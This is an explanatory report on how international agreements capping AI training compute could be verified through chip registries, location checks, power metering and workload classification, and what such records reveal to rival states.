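# Using compute records to verify AI agreements without sharing safety assessments

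## What would an agreement limit, and which records would show compliance?

Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would limit how far states and companies may go in training advanced AI models. Training builds a model's abilities by running huge amounts of data through it on specialised chips. Most of the drafts would control those chips or the amount of computation they perform. No such agreement is in force. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but neither has accepted a limit on training.

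Suppose two governments agreed that no training run may use more than 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Each government treats its leading laboratories as strategic assets and expects the other to cheat if cheating is easy. Each therefore wants proof that the other's runs stay under the limit, but neither wants to hand over its models, data or code to provide that proof. The operator is the party whose chips and training runs are inspected, and the verifier is the rival state or international body that inspects them.

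In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a similar case, in which both states must declare any run above a threshold and open it to monitoring. He argues that a monitor checking whether a run stayed below the threshold would also learn how quickly the other state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises its work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls this difficulty a "transparency-security tradeoff".

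The figure of 10²⁴ comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Other drafts would allow larger runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, and those that name a cap set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations.

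### Counting the computation in a training run

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Developers estimate this total either from the chips or from the model.

The estimate from the chips starts with chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for this work, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format that is standard for training. In practice it falls well short, because parts of the chip sit waiting for data or for the result of an earlier step. The share of peak speed that a workload achieves is its utilisation, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put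 the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. So:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

In a worked example from the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Multiplying that by 3,600 seconds per hour, a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent gives a little over 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about two-thirds of a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

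The estimate from the model needs no knowledge of the chips at all:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data (a token is a word or a piece of one). The six comes from what happens to each token. In a forward pass the model processes the token, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs 2N operations. A backward pass then works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much, or 4N. Together that makes 6N per token. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

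6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

Under the MIRI draft, its developer would need approval.

The formula leaves out some computation, such as the extra work that very long texts require, but it is fairly accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta published, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6 per cent. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on any given token, N has to mean active parameters. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the scores, requires additional computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the attempts, another to compare them with a reference copy of the model, and the usual 6N for the learning itself, for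 a total of about 10N per generated token.

Negotiators would also have to settle which operations count. The Commission includes nearly everything that contributes to a model's capabilities, even generating synthetic data that the developer later discards. It lets developers leave out purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Between rivals, this exemption could reveal roughly how much safety testing an operator does, because the operator would have to explain any work its chips did beyond its declared runs. Erben and colleagues also warn against exempting training techniques meant to make a model safer, because these often make it more capable as well. A treaty would probably do better to count all operations.

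The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, so an operator that declared 9 × 10²³ FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10²⁴ and broken the cap.

### Three kinds of record

A chip registry lists AI chips with their identity, owner and location, from which a verifier can work out how much computing an operator could do. Measurements and logs from data centres, such as power use, network traffic and the chips' own activity records, are evidence of how much computing the chips actually did. In training declarations, operators themselves report what the computing in each run was for.

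The proposals differ in which of these they include. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, five require operators to report how they use their chips, and five provide for some kind of audit of declared training runs. Existing regulation requires even less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 paper, compares compute thresholds in three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and finds that all three rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Self-reporting may be enough for regulating a company that fears a fine, but a rival state seems unlikely to accept it as proof of compliance.

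### Accurate and complete

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, most of them at the research institute RAND, worked out what the records would have to establish between them. What the operator declares must be accurate and within the rules, and the declarations must leave nothing out. Each requirement can fail in two ways, which gives the verifier four kinds of violation to rule out. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP they look like this:

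1. The operator declares a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP that really used 3 × 10²⁴. The declaration is false.
2. The operator honestly declares 3 × 10²⁴ and hopes that nobody objects. The declaration is accurate, but the run breaks the rule.
3. The operator declares one lawful run and quietly uses the same data centre for another. This is an undeclared use of known chips.
4. The operator trains the forbidden model on chips that the verifier has never heard of.

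If the verifier can rule out all four, compliance follows, because every large use of chips is then known and permitted. In practice, the verifier will have some level of confidence about each, and a sensible cheat will choose the one the verifier is least able to rule out. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it where detection is worst. For example, even perfect training declarations give little assurance if a state can hide a data centre.

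An operator could also split a forbidden run evenly between a known data centre and a hidden one, so that neither half looks large. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each separate check at half the overall threshold.

Baker and colleagues' framework covers only large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A thousand H100s at 40 per cent utilisation reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so enforcing the MIRI cap would take finer checking than they had in mind. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would be well within the scale their framework covers.

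The operator's declarations in this framework include the model's parameters, training data and code. Baker and colleagues assume technology that lets the verifier run agreed checks on this material and learn little more than the result, so they do not expect anyone to send it to a rival. They also consider declarations about who owns which chips much less sensitive than declarations about what the chips did, because a competitor could do far more with a copy of the model than with a list of data centres.

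### Three rules an agreement might contain

The rule determines how much of this the verifier needs. Baker and colleagues list nine hypothetical rules, from limits on military models to the sharing of benefits, but three simple ones are enough to show most of the difficulty. They correspond to the three tasks in MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification: tracking chips, confirming that nobody is doing large-scale training, and certifying the results of model evaluations.

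A chip cap limits how many AI chips a party may own. Negotiators would probably express it in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's speed relative to an H100. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. To check a chip cap, the verifier has to find and count the chips but doesn't need to see what they are computing.

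A training cap limits the compute of any single training run, as in the opening example. The verifier has to rule out all four kinds of violation, because it needs to know the true size of the declared runs and have some assurance that there are no others. A chip cap makes this easier. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or half that if the developer used the faster 8-bit number format. But they would pass the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in under three weeks, so small unmonitored clusters are a much bigger gap in the approval requirement than in the ban.

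Under a testing rule, an operator may deploy a model only after it passes specified tests, such as whether it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The verifier has to confirm that the operator ran the right tests, that the model passed, and that the tested model is the one deployed. Otherwise, an operator could submit a weaker model for testing, a trick MIRI mentions. A record of total compute is nearly useless for checking these things, and the tests are themselves assessments of how dangerous the model is.

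### Compliance and safety

A compliance finding is a conclusion about whether a party kept a stated rule. It responds to a concrete, checkable claim, to use the term from *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers. A safety assessment is a judgement of how dangerous a model is or how well its developer manages the risks.

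A training run with 50 billion active parameters and 3 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²³ FLOP. A trustworthy total is enough to support the compliance finding that the run stayed under 10²⁴ FLOP. A safety assessment might be that the model can give a beginner real help in making a pathogen and that its safeguards are easy to get round, which nobody can establish with any confidence without testing the model.

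Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. A state that trained another model like these would break the MIRI cap, even though anyone can already download both. A run under the cap could produce a more dangerous model than either, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving a model took fewer than some number of operations does not settle whether the rule deals with the danger that prompted it.

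Compliance findings and safety assessments may be easy to keep apart under a chip cap, but they are harder to separate under a limit on training compute. The drafters chose to limit training compute because it is a rough guide to what a model can do, so a verifier who learns the size of a run also learns something about the model. How much depends on what the verifier receives. "Under the cap" reveals little, "9 × 10²³" reveals more, and the values of N and D reveal more still. The problem is plainer with a testing rule, because someone has to run a safety test to establish that a model passes. The question is whether a verifier can produce compliance findings that both states trust without also producing safety assessments or giving a rival the means to make them.

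## What can a chip registry prove, and what does it disclose?

To check a chip cap, a verifier needs a full count of a party's chips, which a chip registry could supply. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) contains an early proposal for a registry, a "chip owner directory" that every government would have to trust and that an international consortium might therefore run. The directory was mainly meant to let inspectors pick chips at random and examine their logs, but a reliable list would be useful even without those inspections.

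### From factory to scrap

Shavit's directory starts at the fabrication plants, where monitors would count the chips coming off the production lines, perhaps with cameras running continuously on the key machines. They would have few plants to cover, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Governments could watch for new plants by tracking sales of lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon.

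Each chip carries a unique ID. After the plants print the silicon wafers, other companies cut them up and package the chips. These companies are more numerous and scattered than the plants, so Shavit wants secure transport and a record of who holds the wafers and chips at every step. If any go missing, the last recorded holder is responsible.

When a chip reaches its final buyer, the registry links its ID to that owner, and from then on owners do most of the reporting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which data centre operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where they keep them, and update the entry when a chip is resold. Inspectors visit the declared sites, read the IDs on a random sample of chips and compare them with the registry. Owners also report when a chip breaks or is scrapped.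 Baker and colleagues would track chips until they are destroyed. Shavit would also have the consortium investigate any owner who reported losing a large number of chips, since a reported loss, such as a warehouse fire, could be used to hide them.

Sampling works well against large diversions. Suppose an operator has registered 10,000 chips and secretly moved 100 of them. Inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 16 chips out of 100,000 are missing, they would have to check about 17,000 to have the same chance.

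No amount of sampling will find a chip that never entered the register. For that, the verifier needs the production count and a simple balance:

chips missing = chips made − chips registered − chips destroyed

If the factory count is wrong, so is everything that follows from it.

### Inspectors or signals

Scher and Thiergart compare two ways of confirming that a chip is where its owner claims. One is physical inspection, which they think governments could begin within a year if they wanted to. Inspectors count chips at declared sites. If chips might move between visits, they also install cameras facing the racks and monitor what passes through the gates, for which the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow offer a precedent. Moving chips into fewer buildings would make inspection cheaper. The difficulty is political, because foreign inspectors would enter some of the host country's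 most valuable buildings. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors the whole time.

The alternative is to check location remotely. Servers in known places send a message to the chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. Timings from several servers narrow down where the chip could be.

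The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, to prove that the reply came from the right chip. If the operator can extract the key, an ordinary computer near the servers can use it to answer in the chip's place, and the operator can move the chip anywhere. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would be safe from a capable state with physical access to the chip. In November 2024, they estimated that secure remote checks were at least two years away.

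They also describe a possible shortcut in which existing chips are sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small, secure processor that handles the location checks and disables the chip if anyone opens the enclosure. They allow one to two years for development and another for mass production and fitting. Someone would still have to visit each chip once, and each side would need to be confident that the other had not hidden a back door in the device.

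Remote checks can confirm that a chip is in the right country without revealing which building it is in, which is an advantage for a secretive operator. They are less useful for the most sensitive clusters, which a government would probably want to keep off any outside network.

### What the count settles

Suppose an agreement allows each party 500,000 H100-equivalents. The verifier looks up the type of each registered chip, converts its speed into H100-equivalents and adds them up. If the total is below 500,000 and the verifier has good reason to believe that no large group of chips is missing from the register, the verifier can conclude that the party is complying, without inspecting any models, datasets or code.

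The same register is nearly useless for enforcing a cap on training runs, because the entries for ten thousand chips would be identical whether the chips were training one enormous model, running models for customers or standing idle. It does let a verifier calculate the most computation an owner's chips could perform. A thousand H100s at 40 per cent utilisation can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, so their owner would need almost eight years to reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. A verifier could reasonably decide not to investigate that owner, unless several such owners were pooling their chips. For anyone with much more hardware, the verifier has to find out what the chips did.

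### Looking for hidden chips

Everything so far depends on ruling out hidden clusters, and this is where a registry is weakest. Baker and colleagues distinguish clusters hidden inside known data centres from those on separate sites. For known data centres, they suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check a nuclear facility's design during construction to make sure it has no secret rooms or pipes.

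A separate secret site is harder to find. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres around the world have more than 10 megawatts, and over 80 per cent of data-centre power goes to work other than AI. A site of this size would therefore not stand out, but at 40 per cent utilisation it would reach the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 19 months, or a month if the operator linked 20 such sites. Training across separate sites is less efficient, but a state that wanted to cheat could tolerate the loss.

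For this reason Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory onwards and treat the search for buildings as a backup. Satellites can spot large construction projects, and infrared images can show heat, but neither can reliably distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Supplier records could help with smaller sites, because a data centre needs a good deal of specialised equipment besides chips, and financial audits might reveal spending that no declared project explains. Baker and colleagues class all of these methods as supplementary, since a determined state could evade each of them. But evading one method can make a state easier to detect by another. For example, a state that built its data centre underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few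 companies that know how, and an employee there might reveal the project.

Baker and colleagues rely more on what employees can reveal. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and omit many who build and maintain the data centres. A whistleblower programme would show employees some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so they could notice if a site they had worked on was missing. Regular face-to-face meetings with the verifier would make it harder for a government to silence them, and the programme could offer anonymity and rewards. Verifiers could also interview staff who did not intend to reveal anything and look for inconsistencies. To protect trade secrets, the parties would agree in advance on a narrow set of questions.

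Nobody knows how well this would work against a state that used a small, loyal team and kept it under surveillance. The team could also shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering, although people would still have to pour the concrete and connect the power. Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's cooperation, but their findings are harder to show to third parties. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

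A more drastic approach is to make hidden chips useless. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new licence. But whoever issued the licences could also switch off a rival's AI industry. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting designated chips belonging to the operator issue the licences. In the second case, the verifier would see every licence but could not refuse one.

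### Chips already sold

A new registry would initially be missing many of the chips already in use. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were in use and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. Baker and colleagues cite forecasts that Nvidia would ship another 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Under an agreement, owners would first have to declare their chips, inspectors would have to confirm those declarations, and the few companies that made the chips would have to help trace the rest. Finding chips that owners didn't declare would also depend on intelligence and whistleblowers, which might not find them all.

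A registry that is 99 per cent complete could still offer almost no protection for the MIRI cap. If it missed 1 per cent of 1.5 million H100s and a single operator collected all the missing chips, that operator would have 15,000. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days and 10²⁶ in a little over six months.

Shavit accepts that untracked chips put a lower limit on the size of run that a verifier can reliably detect, and he expects old chips to matter less as new ones get faster. That is true for monitoring whoever is at the frontier, but not for enforcing a fixed cap, because a working H100 performs as many operations as it did when new. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, so the same missing chips could produce a more capable model every year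 until they wear out.

### What a rival learns

A complete registry discloses how much computing power a state has, and a rival can work out from that what the state could train. With 100,000 H100s, for example, a state could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Changes in the registry from one quarter to the next show how quickly the state is adding capacity. If chips are arriving faster than operators install them, the state is probably short of power or buildings. Daley's worry about exposing mobilisation speed and bottlenecks therefore applies to a registry too, even one that contains nothing about training. Owners' names show how the hardware is divided among companies and government bodies, and addresses show which of a state's thousands of data centres contain AI chips.

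Still, none of this is a safety assessment. A rival learns how large a model a state could train, but not whether the state has trained one or what the model can do. Baker and colleagues rank ownership data as less sensitive than usage data for a similar reason.

They acknowledge in a footnote that an adversary could use the list to choose military targets. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk, and that states can deter attacks or shield their data centres.

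Rivals have accepted this kind of exposure before, but that precedent may not reassure a government for long. Baker and colleagues list cyber and physical attacks among the possible responses to a serious violation, and they observe that the known locations of clusters could inform enforcement. So the address list might be used to choose targets for attacks that enforce the agreement, as well as for attacks outside it. That could discourage cheating, but it also gives a government that fears a false accusation a good reason to keep the addresses to itself.

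An agreement could limit the exposure by giving the addresses only to an international body, or by relying on remote checks that confirm only which country the chips are in. Disclosure is harder to limit when inspectors search for hidden chips. A suspicious building may house a government's classified networks, and a state that refuses to let inspectors in will look guilty whether or not it has AI chips there. Tracking chips from the factory also helps here, because a more accurate production count leaves fewer buildings for the verifier to ask about.

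### How far the law has got

The closest thing to a chip registry in recent legislation is probably the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers taking AI chips to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad. Both on-site audits and location signals would qualify, and Commerce would decide which to require. Rehman objects that the text calls only for "periodic" audits, because a company that knows the date can move its chips before the inspectors arrive.

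The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia has since taken a voluntary step toward tracking. At the end of November 2026, it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

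*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The Act had not yet become law, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. By then, evidence that China had obtained Nvidia chips in breach of export controls had angered members of both parties (AFP, *US Congress eyes tightened chip controls after Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

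As a model for an agreement, the Act has a major gap because it would not count the chips inside the United States, which is the figure a Chinese verifier would most want. It covers chips that leave the country and is meant to inform the US government. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection to the three bills. Chinese negotiators may be slow to accept location technology as a neutral means of verification when Congress adopted it to keep chips out of China.

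## How can a verifier account for the computing done in a known data centre?

Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting to rule out undeclared work on registered chips. The verifier compares the computation that the chips could have done in a given period with the computation accounted for in the operator's declarations. If the two amounts nearly match, the difference is too small for a large undeclared training run.

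### The two sides of the balance

The most convenient unit is the chip-hour, which cloud companies already use for billing. If a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, its owner has 21.6 million chip-hours to account for. To confirm that figure, Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on the unit that distributes power to each server, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras to discourage interference. Inspectors would read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do with their own instruments. The owner could examine a random sample of the meters to check for hidden functions.

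The verifier must also calculate how many chip-hours the declared runs should have used, which is harder. The first step is to establish how many operations each run needed, either by calculating the number from the model and data or by re-running parts of the program and counting. (This assumes that the run took place, which requires separate proof.) The verifier then converts operations into chip-hours. There is no fixed conversion rate, because utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the chips, the software and the kind of work. Baker and colleagues describe three ways of dealing with this.

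### Assuming that the operator was efficient

The simplest method is to assume a utilisation and compare chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak speed used for operations the model requires. It excludes repeat runs of the same operation.

Suppose each of the 10,000 chips has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, and the operator declares a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent utilisation, the run explains

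2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 13.9 million chip-hours

or 64 per cent of the total. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent, the same run explains only 11.1 million chip-hours, or 51 per cent.

Now suppose that the operator is honest, that it really achieved 40 per cent, and that the verifier accepts its records for the other 7.7 million chip-hours, which it spent running models for customers. Whether its books balance depends entirely on the verifier's assumption:

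| Utilisation the verifier assumes | Chip-hours the run explains | Other declared chip-hours | Unexplained chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.9 million | 7.7 million | None |
| 50% | 11.1 million | 7.7 million | 2.8 million (13%) |
| 60% | 9.3 million | 7.7 million | 4.6 million (21%) |

At 50 per cent utilisation, 2.8 million chip-hours would be enough for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the MIRI cap. A verifier that assumed this utilisation would have good reason to suspect an operator that had done nothing wrong.

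The verifier can't avoid this by simply assuming 40 per cent. If the operator had in fact reached 50 per cent, the declared run would have needed only 11.1 million chip-hours, and the operator would have 2.8 million to spare with books that still balanced. For this reason Baker and colleagues want the verifier to err on the high side, and they acknowledge that honest operators may then be unable to account for all their computing. The size of the problem follows from a short formula:

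unexplained computation = declared computation × (assumed utilisation ÷ actual utilisation − 1)

The same percentage error therefore leaves a larger gap when the declared run is larger.

The amount of unexplained computation a verifier can tolerate depends on the cap. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier could tolerate a large amount for a while, because 10,000 chips can't do more than 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days even at their theoretical peak. It would have to carry the unexplained amount forward, since a training run can last longer than one accounting period. Under the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chips at 40 per cent utilisation could break the limit in three days, so the verifier would need to explain about 97 per cent of their computation every quarter. An assumed utilisation is far too imprecise for this, because the usual range for language models is 20 to 60 per cent.

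Baker and colleagues suggest ways to narrow the range. The verifier could start with the utilisation developers have achieved on similar models and clusters, then refine that figure with theoretical models of how training uses the hardware. It could also help the operator reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation. Baker and colleagues accept that this would transfer technology but expect the gains to be limited, because developers already commonly reach about 50 per cent utilisation in training. It would still be odd for an agreement meant to restrain AI development to require one state to help its rival train models faster.

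The table's 7.7 million chip-hours of customer work are also an assumption, and they may be harder to account for than the training run. This work is inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, and its utilisation varies widely. An operator may deliberately accept low utilisation to answer customers sooner. If the operator's inference ran at 10 per cent utilisation and the verifier assumed 20 per cent, half of those chip-hours, or 3.9 million, would go unexplained. This gap is larger than the one from the training run.

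### Estimating operations from power

Another method compares operations instead of hours. Every operation uses some energy, so a verifier with power meters could estimate the total:

hardware operations done = energy used × operations per unit of energy

The number of operations per unit of energy changes from moment to moment, so in practice the verifier would add up the results over many short intervals. It would then compare the total with

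hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

HFU, or hardware FLOP utilisation, counts every operation the chip executes, including repeated ones. In training, the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Developers often recompute these results because fetching them from memory can be slower. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the number of operations per token rises from 6N to 8N, and HFU is a third higher than MFU. Inference has no backward pass, so the two figures are normally the same.

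If the operator in the example trained in this way, its chips executed about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations for a declared run of 2 × 10²⁵. A verifier that allowed for the repetition could explain all of them, but one that made the most cautious assumption, that there was no repetition, would be left with 6.7 × 10²⁴ unexplained operations. An agreement could cap the ratio of HFU to MFU or forbid repetition altogether, but Baker and colleagues warn that forbidding it would make training substantially less efficient.

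The verifier also can't apply the most cautious versions of both methods to the same training run. The chip-hour method assumes that training was highly efficient and the power method assumes that the chips repeated no calculations, but efficient training usually involves some repetition.

The energy side of the calculation is even less certain. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, how far the data travels, and the chip's clock speed and temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, even the time of day changed training speed by 1 to 2 per cent. Meters on individual chips would give the cleanest measurements, but fitting them might mean redesigning the servers. A few ordinary meters could cover a whole data centre, but the verifier would have to subtract the power used by cooling, networking and other equipment.

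Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied Nvidia's A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and found that a power meter could, in the worst case, leave an uncertainty slightly larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. Re-running the declared work could narrow this to about a third if the verifier also knew the conditions the chips had run under. Power readings therefore seem much better at showing that a chip was switched on than how many operations it performed.

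### Matching each workload's signature

The remaining method relies on the shape of the measurements. A training run or an inference service produces a characteristic pattern over time in a chip's power draw or in the data going in and out, which Baker and colleagues call its physical signature. The verifier credits the operator with every chip-hour that shows the right pattern:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours that match the signature of a verified workload

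In the example, if 13.9 million chip-hours match the declared run, the run explains those chip-hours and the verifier doesn't have to assume a utilisation. The verifier could learn what pattern to expect by running the same workload on similar hardware that it trusts, or the operator could predict the pattern from a model of the workload. Signatures can also support the chip-hour method, because a software improvement that raised utilisation above the assumed figure might also change the pattern.

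Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. A sensor clamped around the chip's power supply recorded the current while the chip was idle, reading prompts and generating text. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to these recordings to flag anything that looked different. The recordings included no examples of training, but the model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows in which the chip was training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

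The result is promising, but one false alarm every 8.8 hours on each of 10,000 chips would mean more than 1,100 an hour. A verifier could reasonably ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips triggered them together, since a large training run occupies thousands of chips at once. Nobody has yet shown that this works across a data centre, and Kimpson's test used a small model, with 168 million parameters.

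The method depends on complete, uncorrupted recordings of the permitted work. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. The verifier would notice that failure, but a corrupted recording is more serious because the monitor may then miss training without any sign of a fault. The verifier would have to supervise the recordings closely, and it could catch some failures by running a known training job and checking that the monitor reacts. It might also have to make new recordings whenever the operator changed its software enough to alter the pattern.

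### What cloud companies already record

A verifier could use records that companies renting out computing power already keep. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), all of these providers' billing records show which hardware a customer rented and for how many hours, and the customer can hardly alter them. For maintenance, providers also measure their clusters' power use and the traffic between machines. Some log how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are. By design, providers don't normally look at a customer's code, data or training settings.

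Billing records are enough for a rough estimate. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that auditors apply the usual chip-hour formula to each customer, with a default utilisation if nobody has measured the real one. The proposal is for American export controls, but they think such methods could also help monitor international agreements. They expect these audits to be possible within about a year and rate the audits' effectiveness as medium.

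As with a registry, the result is only an upper limit on the computing a customer could have used for training. For most customers, that limit is low enough to rule out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Heim and colleagues expect few customers to have access to enough computing to train the largest models, so a regulator could concentrate on those few.

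The scheme relies on the cloud company as an independent witness to its customers' behaviour. That independence is doubtful even within one country, since some leading developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with cloud companies. It is weaker still between rival states, because a government that wanted to cheat could pressure its cloud companies. A foreign verifier would have to treat the companies' records as another declaration and check them against its own meters. The records would still be of some use, because a false declaration would have to agree with invoices and maintenance logs compiled for other purposes.

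### Telling training from inference

If the verifier could confirm that the 7.7 million chip-hours of customer work in the example were inference, it wouldn't need to know how efficient that work was. Heim and colleagues call this kind of check workload classification. They expect the largest training runs to be recognisable because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet.

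They also cite classifiers that reached 95 per cent accuracy on data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* presents this figure as the accuracy of identifying AI training. But in the original experiment, *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) used chip measurements such as power, temperature and memory use to try to distinguish kinds of neural network, such as image-recognition networks and language models. Their data came from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) and consisted of 3,430 jobs, all of them training, so the experiment can't show how well a classifier separates inference from training.

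Tang and colleagues also tested the classifier in a cooperative setting. They ran well-known networks on a single cluster with one type of chip and labelled the jobs themselves, so nobody had a reason to mislead it. Heim and colleagues doubt that the accuracy would carry over to commercial data centres. Researchers who generate their own data tend to use more uniform software than customers do, and they try fewer kinds and sizes of hardware. Even if the classifier remained 95 per cent accurate, a 5 per cent error rate could be too high when each error might mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In an agreement between states, a false report could lead to a diplomatic dispute.

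More recent work tests whether training, inference and other work can be told apart. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the current that one H200 drew. The recordings covered training and inference for 17 language models, and 25 types of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the recordings into the three categories with 97 per cent accuracy, even though the models tested were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because of the parameter update at the end of each step. The current is quieter during the update than in the rest of the step, probably because memory speed limits the chip.

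The 97 per cent figure comes from a single chip and applies to operators who do not try to mislead the classifier. It is still much better evidence than the Supercloud figure that a verifier could tell ordinary training from ordinary inference. A verifier would also have many chances to recognise a run that lasted weeks, although this helps less if the classifier consistently misclassifies a particular model.

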